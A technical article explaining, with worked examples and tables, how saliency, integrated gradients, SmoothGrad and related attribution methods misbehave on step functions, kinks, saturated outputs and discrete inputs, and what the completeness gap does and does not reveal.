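# How saliency and integrated gradients fail on discrete and non-smooth functions

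## How saliency and integrated gradients score inputs

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Given an input, such as an image or a sentence, they assign each part of it a number, called an attribution, meant to reflect how much that part mattered to the output. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor can use them to see which region of a scan drove a predicted diagnosis.

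Two of the best-known methods are saliency, which researchers applied to deep image networks in 2013, and integrated gradients, which dates from 2017. Both start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Gradients are easy to obtain because the software that trains neural networks already computes them, and they carry a lot of information about smooth functions. But many models are not smooth. A decision tree's output jumps at a threshold, and a network's output can stop rising once there is enough evidence for an answer. Some inputs are also discrete, such as DNA letters, which cannot change gradually into one another. In these cases, an input can matter a lot even when its gradient is zero.

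### From gradients to scores

Both methods treat a model as a function F that takes n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and returns one. A classifier returns a score for each class, so the user picks one class, usually the one with the highest score, and explains its score. The gradient of F at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

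Saliency is the gradient, with or without its sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear model F(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly F depends on xᵢ. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with the partial derivatives as its weights. The paper takes the absolute values of these derivatives and, for colour images, keeps the largest value across the colour channels. A pixel scores highly if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. The absolute value hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class, which is why *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves that version out of its comparison.

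Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of the input, giving xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this product is what xᵢ adds to the output, so the method extends a way practitioners already interpreted linear models. It also implicitly uses zero as a reference point, because the product is a linear estimate of the change in output as the input moves from zero to its present value (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*).

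Integrated gradients makes the reference point explicit. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

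IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though it uses 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation network.

The usual baseline for an image is a black image. For text, it is a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent the word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial alteration can score zero for "elephant", and the photograph's features would then distort the attributions.

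The choice of baseline matters even in very simple models. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data in which one variable had a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 1 in the outcome. That variable contributes about 2 on average when measured from zero, but its contributions centre on zero when measured from its mean, so it looks irrelevant for a typical case. Cui and Fan (2026) say in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that many published methods never state a baseline. They add that a "neutral" input need not produce a neutral output, since an object detector shown a completely black image still returns boxes and class scores.

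Two further methods use no gradients. Occlusion removes or replaces an input and records the change in output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also from 2013, popularised it for images by showing how a classifier's output changes when part of a picture is covered. The score for a single input xᵢ is F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value). This takes one extra run of the model per input, which is slow for an image with many thousands of pixels.

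The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Every input starts at its baseline value, and the inputs switch to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input switches, taken over all possible orders. With n inputs there are n! orders, so in practice software has to sample or approximate.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how these methods can give different scores. Let F(x₁, x₂) be the smaller of the two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, since whichever input switches last produces the rise. Occlusion gives each input 1, because setting either to 0 makes the output 0.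 Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of the first two results to the other is somewhat subjective.

### Three axioms and one worked case

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients by listing axioms they thought any attribution method should satisfy. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs on them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two models that give the same output on every input get identical scores, however they are built. Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs, it must receive the entire difference in output. The later discussion of theorems covers the dispute over whether completeness is desirable.

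Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes along the line, and integrating that rate over the whole line gives the total change in F. This requires F to be continuous, a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote. Standard networks satisfy it, but a decision tree does not.

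Completeness also provides a practical check. The completeness gap is the difference between the computed sum of the attributions and the sum that the axiom requires. On a continuous model, a large gap usually means that m is too small.

The standard illustration is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of modern networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. F rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The function is flat at x = 2, so saliency is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so both methods violate sensitivity.

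Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, the slope, and 0 on the second half, the plateau. The average is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, as completeness requires. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the answer as 2, which leaves out the averaging. Approximating the integral with a five-step sum gives 0.8, a completeness gap of −0.2, and using 25 steps gives 0.96.

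Gradients satisfy implementation invariance, and integrated gradients inherits it from them, but DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, does not satisfy it. At each non-linear unit, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the unit's change in output from the baseline divided by its change in input. This ratio can be nonzero in flat regions, where the gradient is zero, and the method needs only one backward pass. However, the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of how the computation is divided into layers, does not hold for these ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks that receive different DeepLIFT scores.

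### Two questions under one word

An input's "importance" can mean either how the output would change if the input changed now, or how much of the difference between the present output and the baseline output is due to the input. Ancona and colleagues separate the two meanings with a toy model that predicts total capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the gradients, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and the second for $10,000. This reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct because they use different meanings of importance.

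Saliency measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input from its current value. Occlusion also starts from the current values but makes a large change, setting one input to its baseline value and leaving the others fixed. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value take the difference between the current output and the baseline output and divide it among the inputs. Gradient × input multiplies the local gradient by the input's full distance from zero, so it divides the difference correctly only if the gradient stays constant over that distance.

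Ancona and colleagues divide the methods slightly differently, grouping occlusion with integrated gradients because both measure against a baseline. That is reasonable, but occlusion scores do not generally sum to the change in output. In the example of the smaller of two inputs, they sum to 2 when the output changes by 1. On a linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input all give the same scores. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which compares methods for text, makes the same distinction but uses different terms, calling the gradient "sensitivity" and reserving "saliency" for gradient × input and integrated gradients.

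The zero that saliency gives for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 is accurate, because a small change to x at that point does not change the output. It is a mistake to read that zero as an explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0. Much of the reported disagreement between methods may likewise come from treating different measurements as answers to the same question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright argue that such disagreement comes mainly from differences in what the methods measure, and much less from differences in quality. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, because on some functions a method gives the wrong value for the quantity it is meant to measure.

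### Jumps, kinks, saturation and discrete inputs

Four conditions cause most failures of saliency and integrated gradients, and a model can meet several at once. The table gives the scores for one small function per condition, except discrete inputs, which have two. Scores for functions with two inputs are in the order x₁, x₂.

| Condition and function | Baseline → input | Change in output | Saliency | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley value |
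|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | −1 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kink: ReLU(x − 10) | 0 → 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Saturation: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Discrete: x₁x₂ | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Discrete: x₁x₂² | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

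A jump is a point where a function's value changes abruptly. The step function in the table is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump itself, where no finite gradient exists. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) notes, in the context of using gradients to tune a program, that averaging derivatives over any number of sample points gives no information about the jump. Integrated gradients is such an average, so it returns 0 for the step function, although completeness requires 1.

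At a kink, a function is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example, ReLU(x − 10), the output rises from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 9.9 to 10.1, while gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10.1. Integrated gradients works well here because the path crosses the kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. It can fail if the path runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on the path, so the partial derivatives do not exist there and the score is undefined.

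A function saturates where it is flat or nearly flat, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does when x is above 1. Occlusion also fails on the two-input version in the table, which is again from Shrikumar and colleagues. Either input is enough to hold the output at 1, so removing one of them changes nothing and both score zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value split the credit evenly. Saturation can still affect integrated gradients in larger networks. On a flat stretch of the path, the total contribution is zero, but individual inputs can have large contributions that cancel. Walker and colleagues found the gradients from such stretches noisy in image classifiers and proposed giving them less weight. The completeness check cannot detect this problem, because contributions that cancel don't change the sum.

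Discrete inputs, such as bits, words or DNA bases, take only separate values. A network also accepts the numbers in between, and gradient methods depend on how it behaves there. The last two functions in the table both compute logical AND on bits, returning 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise. They differ only at fractional values, which no user will ever enter, yet integrated gradients gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for one function and 1/3 and 2/3 for the other. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to models that agree on all real-valued inputs. With a baseline made of bits, occlusion and the Shapley value evaluate the functions only on bits, so they give both functions the same scores.

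Finding a baseline is also harder. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-zero baseline for text is not a valid input, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

### What the software differentiates

The gradients in all these methods come from automatic differentiation, which follows a program as it runs and applies the chain rule to each operation. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) defines the result as the derivative of the operations executed on the branch the program took. For example, a program might return 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. At x = 3, it takes the first branch and returns a constant, so the computed derivative is zero, even though the comparison x > 0 determined the output.

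*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) writes an if-else statement as π·v₁ + (1 − π)·v₀, where v₁ and v₀ are the results of the two branches and π is 1 or 0 depending on the condition. The expression is smooth in v₁ and v₀, and the software differentiates it with respect to them. It is discontinuous in π, so it has no derivative with respect to π. A jump therefore contributes nothing to the computed gradient, apart from numerical effects very near the threshold.

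Explicit if-else statements are only the most visible case. Hückelheim and colleagues describe sine functions that a library implements as a lookup table. The values are accurate, but the table makes the function piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They also give a program that returns 0 if x equals 0 and returns x otherwise. The function is F(x) = x, which has slope 1 everywhere, but the software computes a slope of 0 at x = 0, a common input value. So implementation invariance, which holds for mathematical gradients, can fail for computed ones.

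Kinks are less of a concern. A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, so the software assigns a value there, typically 0. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) proves that, for nearly all functions used in deep learning, the values computed this way are derivatives in a generalised sense and still obey the chain rule.

### Why known answers are needed

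Systematic tests of attribution methods began in earnest in 2018, mostly on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the attribution maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. The plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible in the maps after much of the network had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. All the data were images: ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

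Tests of this sort can rule out a method but cannot show that it is right, since a map may change with the weights and be wrong both before and after. Their results also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built new tasks for the same kind of test and found that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that had failed in 2018, now passed. The paper adds that the correct map is generally unknown.

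Sundararajan and colleagues objected to testing scores by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. The altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model.

Saliency and integrated gradients are best tested on models whose workings are known in advance. Koenen and Wright used simulated data in their experiment, and they note that most such work has used images and comparatively little has used tables of data. Simulated data help only partly, because a network may not have learned the rule that generated its data, and a strange score could then correctly reflect what the network computes. A threshold, a decision tree or a logical formula removes that doubt, because anyone can read the function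 and work out what each input did.

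## What each method returns at a single threshold

The simplest model with a jump has one input x and one threshold t. Let F(x) be 0 when x is below t and 1 otherwise, as in a rule that approves a loan once the applicant's income reaches a set level. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and t between them, the output rises by 1 along the path. Because x is the only input, any method that divides the change in output among the inputs has to give x a score of 1.

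### A true jump

As with the step function in the earlier table, saliency is 0 everywhere except at t. An applicant one dollar short of the threshold gets the same score of 0 as an applicant with no income, so the score doesn't show where the threshold is or that there is one.

When software computes integrated gradients, it averages these zeros and also returns 0. This holds even if a sample point lands exactly on t, because the software still differentiates a constant there. The completeness gap is −1 whether the software uses 50 steps or 50 million.

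Completeness fails here because it depends on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which requires the function to be absolutely continuous along the path. This means that for any tolerance ε, there is a length δ such that the function's changes add up to less than ε over any collection of separate intervals with total length below δ. The step is not absolutely continuous because it changes by 1 over any interval around t, however short.

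Ordinary continuity does not guarantee that integrated gradients will account for the change in a function's output. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1, yet it is flat on intervals whose lengths add up to the whole path. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give it 0. The function still meets the condition in the footnote by Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a continuous function whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. Nobody is likely to train a network that behaves like the Cantor function, so this error has no practical effect.

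Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and maximum operations are Lipschitz, meaning that their output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Every Lipschitz function is absolutely continuous. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the Lipschitz property to apply the fundamental theorem along a line that crosses kinks.

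Treating the derivative at t as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike with no width and an area of 1, restores completeness on paper. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this convention, which is common in physics, is incompatible with averaging over samples. The spike sits on a single point, so the average of any number of sampled gradients is still zero.

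### A steep sigmoid

An obvious reply is that neural networks are continuous, so a threshold inside one is a steep slope and not a jump. Replace the step with the sigmoid

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − t)))

which climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 within a stretch about 0.009 wide. This function is smooth, so exact integrated gradients satisfies completeness and gives x a score of 1. The trouble comes from the finite sum.

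The gradient of this sigmoid, 1000 × F × (1 − F), peaks at 250 where x = t. Farther from t, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.001 of distance. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the sample points are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, and the score is the average of the 50 gradients.

Suppose t = 0.50, which is one of the sample points. The gradient there is 250. At the neighbouring points, 0.02 away, it is about 1000 × e^(−20), or 0.000002. The score is therefore 250/50 = 5.0.

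Now suppose t = 0.51. The nearest sample points, 0.50 and 0.52, are each 0.01 away, and the gradient at each is about 1000 × e^(−10), or 0.045. The score is therefore 2 × 0.045/50, or about 0.002. Moving the threshold by 0.01 has reduced the score by a factor of more than 2,700, although the true value is still 1.

Averaged over all positions of t between two sample points, the score is exactly 1, so the sum is not biased in any simple sense. It is just almost never right. Only about 1% of positions give a score within 5% of the true value, and nearly half give less than 0.1. More steps narrow the range:

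| Steps | Score if t is on a sample point | Score if t is halfway between two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

About 320 steps keep the score within 5% of 1 unless t is right at an end of the path. The number needed grows in proportion to the slope per unit of path, so a sigmoid ten times as steep needs about 3,200. A fairly gentle sigmoid becomes steep by this measure if the baseline is far enough away.

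Integrated gradients normally takes hundreds of steps on large models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, a 2025 paper that uses the method on language models, tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The results stabilized at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while a Qwen model needed 1,000. Language models also contain a direct counterpart of the steep sigmoid, because a softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference. A later section covers what happens when it saturates.

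### The completeness gap as a test

In the cases above, the completeness gap is −1 for the true jump, +4.0 for the sigmoid with t = 0.50 and −0.998 for the sigmoid with t = 0.51. The gap reveals the failure in all three and takes almost no compute, since it requires only the model's output at the two ends of the path.

The gap can also help distinguish a jump from a steep slope. On a continuous model, the gap goes to zero as the number of steps grows, while a jump leaves a gap however many steps are used. The gap may not shrink steadily, though. For the sigmoid with t = 0.51, going from 50 to 100 steps puts a sample point exactly on the threshold, and the gap moves from −0.998 to +1.50, then falls to +0.32 at 200 steps and +0.01 at 400. A user who doubled the steps once and saw the gap grow might wrongly conclude that the model has a jump.

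Two papers from October 2026 use the gap this way. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph network that models the Earth system, plots the gap against the number of steps for 50 random targets and for the 50 targets with the largest prediction errors. It finds that completeness still varies a lot with 4 steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the gap for each sample as well as the average. Reporting it per sample is good practice for models with thresholds, because the size of the gap depends on where each input's path is sampled.

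A gap near zero is much weaker evidence that the scores are right than a large gap is that they are wrong. The gap is the sum of the errors in the individual scores, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose a model has two inputs, and its output goes up by 1 when x₁ passes 0.3 and down by 1 when x₂ passes 0.6. The output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two inputs act independently, so their contributions are +1 and −1, and occlusion and the Shapley value both return these scores. Integrated gradients returns 0 for both inputs, so both scores are wrong even though the gap is 0.

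Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, note that, in general, the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. They still use it because accurate scores have a small gap and very inaccurate scores usually have a large one, even after some of the errors cancel.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly measures how much error the gap hides. Its method, ExactLine, works on networks built from components such as ReLUs and linear layers, which are linear between kinks, and finds every kink on the path from baseline to input. The gradient is constant between one kink and the next, so multiplying each segment's gradient by its length and adding the results gives the exact integral. The paper compares exact and approximate scores for three networks on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard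 set of small photographs. Even with enough steps for the approximate scores to add up to about the right total, they were off by 25% to 45% on average.

This is the strongest evidence against relying on the gap, and it comes from networks with no jumps. But exact calculation is not a general solution. Swain and Singhi note that ExactLine needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image on large models and can't handle operations that aren't piecewise linear, such as attention.

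Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the trapezoidal rule, which includes both ends of the path at half weight, was much more accurate than the standard sum while using fewer samples. On the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2, it changes the five-step score from 0.8 to exactly 1, though partly because the kink falls halfway between two sample points. It doesn't help with the steep sigmoid, because the two rules differ only at the ends of the path, where the sigmoid's gradient is practically zero.

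### Sampling where the output changes

Most of the 50 steps on the sigmoid's path are wasted on flat stretches. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) found a similar flat stretch in an example from an image classifier. The probability of the predicted class reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from the black baseline to the image and ended at 0.89.

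The method divides the path into a few equal intervals, runs the model at the boundaries, and gives each interval steps in proportion to the square root of the change in output across it. It uses the square root because allocating steps in direct proportion to the change left almost none for intervals where the output changed little. On ImageNet photographs, the method reached a gap of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing, and a gap of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. Using more than eight intervals worsened the results, again because some intervals received too few steps.

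The same scheme works well on the steep sigmoid. With t = 0.51 and eight intervals, it places nearly all of the 50 steps between 0.5 and 0.625, about 0.0025 apart, and the score is within about 2% of 1. But the scheme compares outputs only at interval boundaries, so it would miss a rise and fall within a single interval.

Swain and Singhi place their samples where the gradient changes fastest, rather than where the output does, because a sum departs most from the integral there. They estimate these places from 200 images and use the same points for every other image. With 16 samples, the relative gap for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.40. With 128 samples, there was no benefit (0.066 against 0.065). This may be why Walker and colleagues report that the adaptive scheme they designed for their own variant of integrated gradients makes only a minor difference to the ordinary method.

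A fixed set of points suits thresholds less well than it suits photographs, which tend to become recognisable at about the same brightness. With a baseline of 0 and t = 0.51, an input of 1 crosses the threshold 51% of the way along its path, while an input of 2 crosses it after about 26%.

Samples can be spaced unevenly along the path, but each must be weighted by the length of path it represents. Otherwise the result is a different quantity. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) studies one such quantity, the average of the scores over baselines drawn from along the path. Its completeness gap equals the average output at the sampled baselines minus the output at the original baseline, and adding steps does not remove it. For the sigmoid with t = 0.51 and evenly spread baselines, the score is 0.51 and the gap is 0.49.

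Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), a method from 2023, closes the gap by measuring how much the output actually changes over each step and dividing that change among the inputs in proportion to the squares of their gradients. The scores then add up correctly for any number of steps. On the one-input sigmoid, IDGI gives 1 for every position of t because the only input receives the whole change.

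With two inputs, the method can give badly wrong scores. Suppose the output is a unit step in x₁ at 0.51 plus 0.1 × x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The correct scores are 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 0 at every sample point, so the method assigns 0 to x₁ and the full output change of 1.1 to x₂. Ordinary integrated gradients gives 0 and 0.1, which is also wrong, but the gap of −1 between the sum of its scores and the output change reveals the error, whereas the new scores leave no gap.

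Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, re-ran the experiments on IDGI and found that it is more sensitive to the number of steps than the method it was meant to improve. They trace this to a linear approximation that holds only when the output changes little from one step to the next, a condition that fails at a threshold. *IG-Lens* (2026), which applies the same idea to the layers of a language model, acknowledges that the number of steps no longer controls how closely the scores add up. Users of either method therefore have to check accuracy another way, such as by seeing whether individual scores settle as the number of steps increases.

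None of these schemes helps with a true jump, because every gradient they could sample is zero. The remedy is to use the model's outputs instead of gradients. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with banks' stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, recommends Shapley values for discrete changes, possibly alongside integrated gradients for smooth ones. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes a method that switches to Shapley values only where the path crosses a jump. The section on decision trees covers this method.

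### Averaging over noise

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a popular way of cleaning up saliency maps. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages their gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that averaging cancels out fluctuations in the gradients and leaves the main signal.

SmoothGrad does not detect a nearby threshold, even though some of the noisy copies fall on the other side of it. The function is flat on both sides, so the gradient at each copy is 0, and so is the average.

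Yet noise really does smooth the function. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The average output over noisy copies, G(x), is the probability that x + ε is at or above t. This probability rises smoothly with x, and its slope is

G′(x) = e^(−(x − t)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

With x − t = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the slope is 1.995 × 0.882, or about 1.76. SmoothGrad returns 0.

The two numbers differ because SmoothGrad takes the derivative before averaging, while G′ averages first. Suppose the input shifts by h = 0.001. For almost every noise value, the input stays on the same side of the threshold and the output doesn't change. In about 0.176% of cases, the input crosses the threshold and the output changes by 1, which is a rate of 1/0.001 = 1,000. The average rate is 0.00176 × 1,000 = 1.76. If h is ten times smaller, crossings are ten times rarer and the rate at each is ten times larger,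 so the average stays the same. G′ is the limit of this average as h goes to zero, so it is about 1.76. SmoothGrad takes the limit separately for each fixed noise value, gets 0 every time, and averages those zeros. On a Lipschitz function the rates are bounded, so the order makes no difference.

The slope of G can be estimated without any gradients. G is an average of F weighted by the bell curve of the noise, and moving x only moves the bell curve, which is smooth even when F isn't. Differentiating the bell curve gives

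G′(x) = average of [F(x + ε) − F(x)] × ε / σ²

Subtracting F(x) doesn't change the average, because ε averages to zero, but it keeps a large constant in the output from adding noise to the estimate. In the example, F(x) is 1, so only the 31% of copies that fall below the threshold contribute. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Each copy's value has a standard deviation of about 3, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes roughly 900 copies. With many inputs, adding noise to all of them at once makes the estimate for each one even noisier.

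*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, given enough samples, SmoothGrad agrees with C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at noisy copies of the input. The proof relies on Stein's lemma, which the paper states for functions that have a derivative almost everywhere. A step function meets that condition, but the lemma is false for it, and SmoothGrad gives 0 while C-LIME gives 1.76. The lemma also requires absolute continuity, so the equivalence holds for ordinary networks but not for models with jumps.

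Suh and colleagues studied the same discrepancy in robotics, where engineers tune a controller by following gradients through a physics simulator. Contact between objects can make the outcome jump. For example, a ball either clears a wall or hits it. In their simplest example, the step function, the averaged gradients are wrong and have zero variance, so the samples don't reveal the error. In one of their tests, tuning with the averaged gradients made no progress on a flat region, while the estimator based on function values found the best throw. In another, following the averaged gradients took the controller over a cliff in the objective, and it didn't recover.

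Making the simulator continuous did not solve the problem. On a steep slope, the average is correct in theory but depends on rare samples that a small batch will probably miss, which Suh and colleagues call "empirical bias". For example, when the sigmoid has slope factor 1,000, x − t = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, only about 1.6% of noisy copies land in the stretch where it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99. If SmoothGrad uses 50 copies, there is a 44% chance that all of them miss this stretch, but a single copy near the centre can add as much as 5 to the average.

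There is a way to detect the problem from the samples themselves. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare how much the outputs vary with how much the gradients vary. On a smooth function, large swings in the output should come with either a large average gradient or a wide spread of gradients. Their test trusts the gradients only if

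variance of gradients ≥ 2(1 − c) × (variance of outputs)/σ² − 2 × (average gradient)²

where c is a tolerance, set to 0.3 in their main comparison, and the left side also includes an allowance for sampling error. A straight line passes, because its average gradient accounts for all the variation in its output. For the step function in the example, the variance of the outputs is 0.213, so the right side is about 7.5. The left side is 0 before the allowance, and the test rejects the gradients. Since it needs only outputs and gradients at noisy copies, a user of SmoothGrad could run the same check with one extra calculation.

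Onoda and colleagues also report that this bias mattered little in standard robotics tasks, where controlling the variance was enough. This may not hold for attribution, because a controller gets thousands of updates and can recover from some bad ones, while an attribution is usually computed once.

A simpler option is to change the input by a fixed amount and record the change in output. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends this over derivatives for tree-based models, because a large enough step will often cross a jump. When the method is applied to many data points, the spread of the results also indicates what share of them crossed a jump. The result depends on the step size, which the user has to choose. For an applicant 0.1 below the threshold, a step of 0.05 gives 0 and a step of 0.2 gives 1. Both results are correct, but a step size is easier to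 defend when it corresponds to a real-world change, such as a plausible pay rise.

### Kinks and nearby inputs

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness even when the path crosses a kink, but its scores can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with F(y₁, y₂) = |y₁ − y₂| and a baseline of (0, 0).

For the input (1, 1.01), y₂ is larger than y₁ all along the path from the baseline, so F = y₂ − y₁ and the gradient is −1 for y₁ and +1 for y₂. Multiplying by the distances from the baseline gives scores of −1 and 1.01, which add up to the output of 0.01. For the input (1, 0.99), y₁ is larger all along the path, so the gradients are +1 and −1 and the scores are 1 and −0.99. These also add up to the output of 0.01, so the completeness gap is zero in both cases.

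| | (1, 1.01) | (1, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Saliency | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | −1, 1.01 | 1, −0.99 |
| Occlusion | −1, −0.99 | −0.98, −0.99 |
| Shapley value | 0, 0.01 | 0.01, 0 |

The two inputs are almost identical and have the same output, but integrated gradients reverses which number raised the output and which lowered it. The score for y₁ jumps by 2 however close the inputs are. At (1, 1) the score is undefined, as in the earlier example, where the function returned the larger of two inputs.

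Occlusion and the Shapley value barely change, because they use only the outputs at a few separate points, and those outputs are continuous. The two methods also give different results, because occlusion measures the large increase in distance from removing either number, while the Shapley value averages that increase with the effect when the other number is still at zero.

Saliency also flips, but its flip accurately reflects the function, whose slope reverses at the kink. Integrated gradients was designed partly to avoid depending on the slope at a single point, but it fails to do so here because a tiny change in the input moves the entire path from one side of the kink to the other.

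Lundstrom and colleagues also prove when this cannot happen. If the gradient of F is Lipschitz with constant L, the partial derivative for input i never exceeds M in size, and input i ranges over an interval of length r, then the score for input i changes by at most (M + rL/2) times the distance the input moves. Networks with smooth activation functions meet these conditions on a bounded range of inputs, but ReLU networks generally don't.

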